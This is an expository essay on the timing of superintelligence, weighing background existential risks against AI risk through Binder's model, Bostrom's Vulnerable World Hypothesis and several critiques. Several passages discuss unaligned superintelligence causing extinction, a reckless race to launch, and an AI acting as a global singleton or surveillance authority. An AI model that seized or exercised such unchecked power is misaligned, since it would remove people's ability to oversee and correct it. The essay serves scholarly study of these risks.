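# Background existential risk and the timing of superintelligence

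## Why other existential risks matter to the timing of superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord described two ways that potential could be lost without extinction: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilization, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts could each lead to extinction or such a loss. So could superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The main worry is that a superintelligence might not be aligned, meaning that it would not do what its makers, or humanity, would want, and that people might have no way to stop it.

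Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described machine intelligence as a source of both unprecedented risks and opportunities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argued that an aligned superintelligence could help states avoid war, counter new bioweapons and stabilize other developments that might threaten the future.

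Anyone deciding when to build such a system therefore faces a trade-off. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make the system safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed to every danger that the system might have removed. That exposure is a reason to hurry if the dangers are large, but if they are tiny, waiting does little to reduce humanity's chance of survival.

### State risk and step risk

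The risks on the two sides of the trade-off accumulate differently over time. A state risk comes from being in a given situation, and it grows with the time spent there. The usual example is an asteroid strike. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* points out that, unless someone learns to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing into a new situation, and the clearest example is the launch of superintelligence. Waiting ten more years before the launch does not in itself add to that risk.

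Bostrom set out the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and appears to have originated it. Ord also uses it in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), but calls step risk "transition risk".

Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) plots the chance that humanity is still alive over time. A constant state risk makes the curve decay exponentially, while a step risk makes it drop suddenly. The timing of the drop does not affect the chance of surviving to a fixed date after it, provided that neither the size of the drop nor the danger afterwards depends on the timing. With superintelligence, both may well depend on it. Safety research can shrink the drop, and a successful launch would flatten the curve that follows. Sandberg concluded that a risky transition which lowers state risk should come earlier "if it does not become worse". That condition is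 hard to meet for AI because an earlier launch is probably more dangerous.

### Binder's model

Damon Binder combined the two kinds of risk in a single model in 2021. The model starts from a background hazard, *d*, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from all causes other than the launch of superintelligence. Humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time, and one launched after *T* years is aligned with probability *p*(*T*). An aligned system ends all other danger and humanity achieves its full potential, while an unaligned one causes extinction. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, so the model counts all good outcomes as equal and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction.

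To reach the good outcome, humanity has to survive until the launch. With a constant hazard, each short stretch of time removes the same fraction of whatever chance of survival is left, which gives

chance of surviving to *T* = e^(−*dT*).

At a hazard of 0.1% a year, for instance, the chance of getting through a century is about 90.5%. The launch must then go well, so

chance of a good outcome = *p*(*T*) × e^(−*dT*).

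Whether to wait a little longer depends on whether this product is rising or falling. Its rate of change is

e^(−*dT*) × [*p*′(*T*) − *d* × *p*(*T*)],

where *p*′ is the speed at which the chance of alignment improves. The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Waiting helps as long as

*p*′/*p* > *d*.

Delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of alignment, *p*, is growing by a larger percentage of its current value each year than the background hazard, *d*. Suppose *p* is 50% and another year of research would raise it to 51%. That is a proportional gain of 2%, which far outweighs a hazard of 0.1%. If *p* is already 99% and another year would add only 0.05 percentage points, the hazard is larger and it is time to launch. Because *p* can never exceed 1, waiting is right whenever *p* is rising by more than *d* a year in absolute terms, whatever its current level.

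The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this the safety-versus-exposure condition. Bostrom summarises it by saying that the best moment comes when the proportional rate of "safety improvement" equals the background hazard. This wording is slightly loose and can mislead, because the rate that matters is the proportional growth of *p*, the chance of success, rather than the proportional fall in AI risk. If AI risk falls by 10% every year, a reader who compared that 10% with a background hazard of 0.1% would conclude that waiting is always better. But *p* grows more slowly as the risk shrinks, by 10% a year when the risk is 50%, 1.1% when it is 10%, and only 0.1% when it is 1%.

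### The break-even AI risk

Those last figures already contain Binder's main result. Write *q* for the AI risk, so that *q* = 1 − *p*, and suppose that it falls exponentially at a rate *r*. The chance of alignment then improves at the speed *r* × *q*. Further waiting stops helping when

*r* × *q* = *d* × (1 − *q*),

and solving for *q* gives the break-even AI risk:

*q* = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

Humanity should wait while AI risk is above this level and launch superintelligence when it is below. The formula does not include the starting level of AI risk, which affects how long the wait lasts but not the risk at which it should end.

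Binder's example assumes a background hazard of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year. The break-even risk is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The table below adds a starting AI risk of 50%, chosen purely for illustration.

| Years before launch | Chance that the system is aligned | Chance of surviving until launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
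| 20 | 93.2% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| 39 | 99.0% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The best launch date is about 39 years away, when AI risk reaches 1%. Launching about twenty years too early loses nearly four percentage points, compared with roughly one for launching about twenty years too late. On these numbers, launching too early is the worse error, although a much higher background hazard would change that.

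The calculation changes for an actor that cares mainly about its own survival. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its survival at 1%, even in fairly peaceful times. With the same rate of safety progress, its break-even risk is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. It would rationally launch a system nine times as dangerous as any that humanity as a whole should accept.

Binder concluded from this that sharing a safety technique can raise existential risk, if it brings the danger below a selfish actor's threshold for launching but not below humanity's. Suppose that AI risk stands at 12%, a level at which the government would hold off, and someone publishes a technique that halves it. The government then launches, and everyone faces a 6% chance of extinction when humanity would have done better to wait.

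### Why slow progress favours launching

The rate *r* is in the denominator of the formula, so slower safety progress raises the risk worth accepting. With a hazard of 0.1%, the break-even risk is about 1% if AI risk falls by 10% a year, about 9% if it falls by 1% a year, and 50% if it falls by only 0.1% a year. Slower progress makes waiting less worthwhile, though it does not make launching any safer, because each extra year brings the same exposure to other risks and improves alignment by less. If research achieves nothing, a system with a 10% chance of being aligned will still have a 10% chance a century later, and humanity will have faced a century of other risks for no gain.

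Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows a related pattern for a different question. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, so ordinary death takes the place of the background hazard, and it leaves humanity's long-term survival for future work. With an initial AI risk of 50%, the optimal launch time in its tables is immediate if safety improves by 1% a year, after 9.4 years if it improves by 10% a year, and after 1.7 years if it improves by 90% a year. The delay is longest at intermediate rates because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon removes the need to wait.

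A constant background hazard also means that humanity should launch superintelligence eventually, however dangerous the system, because the chance of surviving without it shrinks towards zero over time and any chance of success is better than none. Delay can at most raise the chance of alignment to 100%, so waiting longer than (1/*d*) × ln(1/*p*(0)) years must be worse than launching today, where *d* is the annual hazard and *p*(0) is the current chance of alignment. If the chance of alignment is 50% now and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the longest wait that could be worthwhile is about 690 years.

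"Eventually" can thus be a very long time, and the argument works only if the hazard never fades. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a more general survival formula, which replaces *dT* with the total hazard over all future years. Humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely if that total is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, the total is 0.1 and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%. Humanity would then probably survive even if it never built superintelligence, though Binder's model counts only a future with aligned superintelligence as a good outcome.

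### The assumptions in dispute

The algebra is easy, but it is hard to know what to put into it. The disagreement is about the size of *d*, how fast AI risk falls, and whether an aligned superintelligence would end all other risk.

When *d* is small compared with *r*, the break-even risk is nearly proportional to *d*, so overestimating the background hazard tenfold makes the acceptable AI risk almost ten times too high. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, this judgment was a big part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

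The same guide reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless star system and such a civilization must be very hard to pass. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, since one that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did. Other dangers, including ones that nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight. The argument is suggestive but inconclusive, because the hard step may be long past, for example at the origin of life, and a hostile AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

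The speed of safety progress is no better known. Binder assumed 10% a year, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In Gan's own scenario, fitted to the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the hazard from AI halves every 2.9 months if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety. That is nearly thirty times Binder's rate. If that rate could last and the background hazard were 0.1%, the break-even risk would fall from about 1% to less than 0.04%.

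Progress may also be uneven. Bostrom expects moderate gains before the final system exists, rapid gains in the weeks or months after researchers can study it, and slower gains later. Binder's condition doesn't account for this, because it compares only the present rate of improvement with the present hazard. During a slow period, the chance of alignment might grow more slowly than *d*, and a planner who applied the condition each year would then launch just before the most productive research began.

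The remaining premise is that superintelligence, if it goes well, will eliminate the other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents this as a sceptic's objection to preparing for other challenges now. The objection is that people could use aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, so only alignment needs work beforehand. Binder's model requires an assumption at least as strong, because it sets the risk after a successful launch to exactly zero. Any hazard that remained after the launch would reduce the benefit of hurrying. A hazard that superintelligence could not reduce at all would give no reason to hurry, however large it was, since people would face it whether or not they hurried.

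## The case for sooner: superintelligence could end a growing danger

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an aligned superintelligence would reduce nearly all of the background risk. It could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or help people settle space so that no single disaster could kill everyone. These natural risks are small over the relevant decades, and the larger gains would come from reducing the dangers that people create. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes with new technology than people do. If it also became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a decision-maker with no rival in the world, it could prevent the wars, arms races and overuse of shared resources that arise when states fail to cooperate.

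### Why the order of arrival matters

Some technologies that could endanger humanity do not exist yet. One of Bostrom's examples is advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build materials and machines atom by atom, which armies or terrorists could use to make new weapons. Synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, raises a similar worry. An aligned superintelligence could help people manage these technologies, but these technologies would not make superintelligence safer. Humanity faces the risk from superintelligence in either order, but if superintelligence comes last, humanity must also survive the risks from each of the others.

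A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Let *s* be the chance that the launch of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does if people have to manage it alone. Then

chance of survival with superintelligence first = 1 − *s*,

chance of survival with nanotechnology first = (1 − *n*) × (1 − *s*).

The second number is always smaller, even if superintelligence is by far the riskier technology. With *s* at 20% and *n* at 10%, the chances are 80% and 72%. If developers can build superintelligence first only by launching a less carefully tested system, doing so is still worthwhile on these figures as long as the risk from that system stays below 28%. With three such technologies on the way, each with an independent 10% risk, the limit rises to about 42%.

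The argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive, not on their dates. If every technology arrived twenty years later in the same order, the risk of existential catastrophe would be the same, apart from the small natural risks of those twenty years. Bostrom accepted this, and his more general advice was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The argument therefore supports hurrying superintelligence only if nobody can hold the other technologies back.

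Bostrom (2003) made an earlier, less qualified version of this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He reasoned that humanity will probably have to take the risk of building superintelligence one day, so it should do so before nanotechnology adds a second risk. He concluded that the way to minimize overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". By 2014 he had added that this argument holds only if launching superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens, which he doubted.

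### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The order of arrival matters only if some dangerous technology is coming. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, which makes it possible to think about such a technology without knowing what it will be. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution, and it cannot put a ball back.

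Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and if he had kept quiet, they would have discovered it themselves. A government could have shut every physics department, but some of the students would have worked out why, and it could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Eventually, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

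The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
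- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, though about seven billion people would still be alive. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis in which the result is an existential catastrophe. He sets it aside because he is asking what would justify drastic changes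 in government, and a lesser disaster could do that.

#### Four ways to be vulnerable

The easy nuclear bomb is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

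In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". For much of the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that each superpower could expect to retaliate after any attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area. The side that struck first would then have suffered fairly little damage, and fear of being attacked could have started a war that neither side wanted.

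In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each do a little damage, so no powerful actor is needed. In the hypothetical case of "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Each driver or factory contributes little to the warming, and almost everyone has a reason to keep emitting. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of income could tempt half the world into an action of this kind.

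The remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents that even well-coordinated people would have risked, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the dangers. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists put the chance of this at almost zero, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

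#### Four ways to stabilize the world

A vulnerable world may still survive, and Bostrom considers four ways to protect it. One is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Holding back particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, makes more sense but may only delay the danger.

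Another approach is to change people's motives. This could help greatly when the danger comes from a handful of states, but much less against a Type-1 vulnerability, where Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one willing user or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across those six orders of magnitude, halving the supply of willing users lowers that supply by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 5% of the range.

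That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Such policing could stop individuals, but stopping a state from launching a first strike would require a global authority able to restrain states. Some dangers would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories would put everyone at risk.

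In Bostrom's view, the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but they would have to exist before an emergency. Reliable surveillance takes years to build and international agreements can take decades, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. States have understood the danger of nuclear weapons since the early Cold War and have still managed only limited disarmament.

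### From strong governance to early superintelligence

Bostrom does not argue in the 2019 paper that superintelligence should come sooner. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He says the hypothesis is one reason in favour of mass surveillance and global government, but he gives no overall verdict on either.

This supports hurrying only if superintelligence would supply the missing governance, and do so safely. That premise has some appeal, because governments have failed for decades to solve coordination problems that everyone could see, and an aligned superintelligence might negotiate and verify agreements that they could not. It might also invent defences that make intrusive policing unnecessary. If a black ball is coming and ordinary politics is too slow, superintelligence may be the best protection available.

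But superintelligence could itself be a black ball. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might create a Type-2a vulnerability, and in a note he gives the example of a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Hurrying to build superintelligence to escape other vulnerabilities could create this one. A system powerful enough to police the whole world could also make a bad regime permanent.

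The break-even AI risk in Binder's model also depends heavily on what share of devastating disasters would be existential. Suppose that a new technology created a lasting 5% yearly chance of devastation, while AI risk fell by 10% a year. If every such disaster were existential, the break-even AI risk would be 0.05/0.15, or 33%. If only one in ten were, the technology's existential risk would be 0.5% a year and the break-even AI risk would be about 5%. Someone could therefore fully accept the hypothesis and still have little reason to launch a dangerous AI.

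### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the paper's first release in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage, with guns, germs or computer hacking, but said he had never seen a data series showing such a trend. The post also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked for one and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. He found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

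The best reply is that the hypothesis doesn't predict a trend. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, nobody could have learned this from a graph of past attacks before someone discovered how to make them. The missing trend is evidence against a different claim, that the background hazard is already rising. Without that claim, the case for sooner depends on a possible future jump in the hazard, and its urgency is much harder to judge.

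Hanson also objected to Bostrom's treatment of governance. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government, because he considers them well known. Hanson answered that anyone studying unfamiliar benefits should look equally hard for unfamiliar costs, and that policies designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to turn out badly. One possible reply is that Bostrom wants only narrow powers to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization, though it is less clear that powers that strong would stay narrow.

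### Would an open society be safer?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, objected that surveillance would be a bad choice even for someone who cared only about existential risk, because a state able to prevent disasters will not necessarily do so. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, for instance, yet almost every country has them because they benefit a small and politically active group. Tabarrok would rather leave decisions about technology to many competing people, so that one person's mistake is not imposed on everyone. He also pointed out that the urn contains antidotes, such as better vaccines or protective equipment, which might defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. Faster progress would bring them sooner.

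However, an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. Also, if protective equipment were enough to prevent devastation, the virus would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. This second reply is correct but somewhat hollow, because it defends the hypothesis by definition and leaves open how many black balls there are. Neither reply refutes Tabarrok's point about incentives.

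In the same essay, Tabarrok said it would be disastrous to give an AI access to most of what people see and hear, along with the power to send armed soldiers after anyone it judged dangerous. He agreed that many safety researchers might welcome this from a properly aligned superintelligence, but called the point nearly empty because such a system will do good by definition. The case for sooner has the same weakness. It is persuasive about what an aligned system could do, but it doesn't help us decide whether the system about to be launched is aligned.

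Economic theory gives some support to Tabarrok's preference for speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can reduce total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and, as it gets richer, becomes willing to give up more for safety. This does not hold when policy fails in extreme ways or when acceleration itself adds to the danger, as a rushed launch of superintelligence could well do.

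### Would surveillance create more enemies?

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply by the astronomer Milan Ćirković in *Global Policy*, extends Bostrom's framework in two ways. In one of them, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop.

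A novel is weak evidence for how large this effect is, though historians have often remarked on the cult of death in totalitarian movements. Bostrom's estimate about motives also limits how much the effect matters. If halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5% or 10% of Type-1 risk, doubling it should add only a similar amount, and effective surveillance might prevent far more than that. Bostrom adds that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a more oppressive one built in a panic. But this argument assumes that someone would otherwise build the oppressive one, and a regime that used surveillance to stay in power forever would be a catastrophe whether or not it radicalized anyone.

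The other addition is a map of possible technologies. Ćirković thinks that the urn makes invention look too random. New technologies build on existing ones, so researchers could chart which lines of work lead towards danger. This matters for timing because the order-of-arrival argument depends on which technologies are coming and when. A good map might show that no black ball is close, or that governments could block the research leading to one without help from superintelligence. Drawing the map might also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread hazardous information, and a chart of the worst possible technologies would interest people who want to cause harm.

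### The Great Filter and unknown dangers

The arguments so far concern dangers that someone can at least describe. The Great Filter argument that *Superintelligence 27* reports from Kenzi Amodei suggests that the background hazard could be large even if every danger on the list looks small. Since none of the roughly 10^22 detectable stars has a visible civilization, the chance that a given star produces one must be tiny. That chance is a product:

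chance that life begins × chance that it becomes intelligent × chance that an intelligent species survives to spread through space.

If the first two factors are fairly large, the third must be extremely small. Some common cause, other than an AI that spreads through space, would then be stopping almost every civilization at about humanity's stage or later. A civilization with an aligned superintelligence would presumably be fairly safe, so civilizations probably fail before they build one. Superintelligence might therefore prevent this failure if it arrived in time.

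Amodei supported placing the filter in the future with anthropic reasoning, which treats one's own existence as evidence. More observers will find themselves in humanity's position if early life often gets this far than if it rarely does. On one view, being in that position is therefore evidence that the early steps are easy, and the absence of any sign of other civilizations then implies that the hard step lies ahead. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of inference is sound. A reader of *Superintelligence 27* also objected that if humanity might be living in a computer simulation, its position is weaker evidence of how often real civilizations get this far.

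A more down-to-earth reply in the same discussion is that the known risks, even added together, do not look nearly deadly enough to explain the filter. A danger that destroyed 99% of civilizations would account for only two of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would have to destroy almost every species that discovered them, including the cautious and the lucky, and nothing known about either suggests that they would. Amodei took this as a reason to fear unknown dangers more, but it is at least as natural to conclude that the filter lies in the past. In that case the empty sky is very weak evidence about humanity's prospects, because it would look the same whether the danger ahead were 1% or 99%.

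A future filter may not be a reason to hurry, either. Amodei also inferred from the silence that AI is harder to build than it seems, which would make it a less dependable escape. Another reader suggested racing to build self-replicating space robots instead, because a civilization that launched them would have done something that no other appears to have done. A danger that had stopped nearly every civilization would presumably have stopped many that were rushing towards superintelligence.

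## The case for later: AI may be the larger risk and may not remove the others

People who want superintelligence to come later rely on two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that although an aligned superintelligence would make the world much safer, the launch is so dangerous that more preparation is worth decades of exposure to other risks. The second is that total risk would not fall much after the launch. Someone can accept either argument without the other, and they change the calculation in different ways.

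### Waiting as the smaller risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, mainly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. *Superintelligence 27* lists his other reasons. With enough computing power, developers can build a system by brute force without understanding it well. Cheap hardware also lets small projects compete, and these may care less about safety. If a lot of spare hardware exists when the first machine intelligence appears, it could improve very quickly and leave people little time to respond. Bostrom saw one advantage in that speed, since it makes a singleton more likely. He was judging from the "impersonal perspective", which counts future generations as well as people alive today. His 2026 paper often favours an early launch, but it considers only existing people, so the two conclusions don't conflict.

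In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by one percentage point. He used Ord's estimates to put state risks, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. He concluded that if state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

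Including technologies that do not exist yet narrows the gap between AI risk and the other risks. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other future man-made dangers into a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He suggested that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the other dangers were larger than AI risk or growing. But the best timing depends on how much risk each year of waiting adds and removes, not on the totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, while McAleese expects a year of research to remove a full percentage point of AI risk. On his figures, each year of waiting removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds, so humanity should use all fifty years.

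That margin leaves less room for error than the earlier one. McAleese argued that an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That much error is acceptable when one side is 300 times larger than the other, but not when it is twelve times larger. If a year of research reduced AI risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear.

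Delay could also make AI more dangerous. McAleese pointed out that if hardware keeps improving while AI development pauses, more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence when the pause ends, and they will find it harder to coordinate. A war between great powers could also destroy the cooperation that careful development needs, even though it would probably not end civilization. Binder's model would count such a war as a fall in the chance of alignment rather than as part of the background hazard, because the war is not itself an existential catastrophe. A planner who looked only at *d* would therefore underestimate the danger of waiting.

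Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider the launch far more dangerous than McAleese does. Bostrom describes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as calling on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its supporting computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. According to the philosopher Émile Torres, Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95%.

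If the chance of alignment is only 5%, a background hazard of 0.1% a year hardly matters as long as safety research makes any progress. A year's work that raises the chance to just 5.1% is a proportional gain of 2%, twenty times the hazard. In Binder's model, the longest wait that could be worthwhile is about 3,000 years when the chance of alignment starts at 5%, compared with about 690 years when it starts at 50%.

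A high risk from AI justifies waiting only if the chance of success can improve in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept this. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

Many people who want to delay superintelligence agree that a permanent ban would be a great loss. When Bostrom told an interviewer that it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI, some commentators treated the remark as a change of sides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that the people he knew who feared AI mostly shared Bostrom's view, and also agreed that AI could help prevent disasters from biology or nanotechnology. He quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said the institute's leaders would regard never building advanced AI as the worst catastrophe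 in history.

Mowshowitz would prefer never building superintelligence to a 50% risk of extinction, though he would accept a risk of 2%. Binder's model cannot represent this preference, because it counts a future without superintelligence as a failure. Anyone who places some value on such a future should demand a safer system before launching, because a failed launch would destroy that value too.

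### If the danger outlasts the launch

So far, the calculation has assumed that a successful launch ends all other danger. Suppose instead that it leaves a residual hazard, *h*, which is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe once an aligned superintelligence exists. Over a fixed period of *N* years, humanity then spends *T* years under the background hazard and the remaining *N* − *T* years under the residual one:

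chance of surviving *N* years = *p*(*T*) × e^(−*dT*) × e^(−*h*(*N* − *T*)).

The period has to be fixed because any constant hazard, however small, eventually drives the chance of survival to zero. Collecting the terms that contain *T* gives

*p*(*T*) × e^(−(*d* − *h*)*T*) × e^(−*hN*).

The last factor is the same whenever the launch happens, so it has no effect on timing. Waiting helps as long as

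*p*′/*p* > *d* − *h*,

and the break-even AI risk becomes

*q* = (*d* − *h*) / (*d* − *h* + *r*).

The case for haste therefore depends on how much of the background hazard superintelligence would remove. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, the break-even AI risk is about 1% if superintelligence removes the whole hazard and about 0.5% if it removes half. If it removes none, the break-even risk is zero, and waiting is right as long as research is still improving safety. If the hazard that remains after superintelligence is higher than the background hazard, waiting improves the chance of surviving the period even when safety research has stalled.

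### A century of technology in a decade

The residual hazard may stay high partly because superintelligence would invent things quickly, including weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. Once AI matches human researchers, they expect its research effort to grow at least fivefold a year, even if the computing power used to train new systems stops increasing. Over ten years, that would be about a ten-million-fold increase, enough to allow for long delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment.

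The weapons MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind include engineered pathogens that spread fast and kill nearly everyone they infect, and insect-sized drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one of these drones for every person on Earth. Automated factories could also build far larger nuclear arsenals. The two doubt that today's arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but think that arsenals orders of magnitude larger might. New defences can also be destabilizing. A country with a reliable missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this rapid development of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years.

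Faster progress can raise the yearly risk without raising the total. If the same inventions would have arrived anyway, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving either a century at 0.1% risk a year or a decade at 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human decisions will not speed up with the technology, though they do not claim that fast progress is worse overall. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

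Defence could speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for tracking new pathogens. AI can help design all of these, but someone still has to manufacture and install them, so the protection may come later than the weapons.

The effect on timing depends on whether the extra danger lasts. A permanently higher hazard enters the formula as *h* and favours delay. A dangerous decade that follows the launch, whenever it happens, is more like a step risk. If humanity has a 90% chance of getting through that decade, the 10% risk is the same for a launch in 2030 or 2050, so it cancels out of the comparison. It becomes a reason to wait only if people use the time to prepare. If a year of preparation raised the chance from 90% to 90.2%, the gain would outweigh a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

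MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation has to come before superintelligence, such as agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions. This is a good reason to start preparing now, but it supports a later launch only if governments would use the extra years to prepare.

### Does the time of perils end?

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that if risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, still more powerful inventions should make it higher, unless humanity soon learns to manage them.

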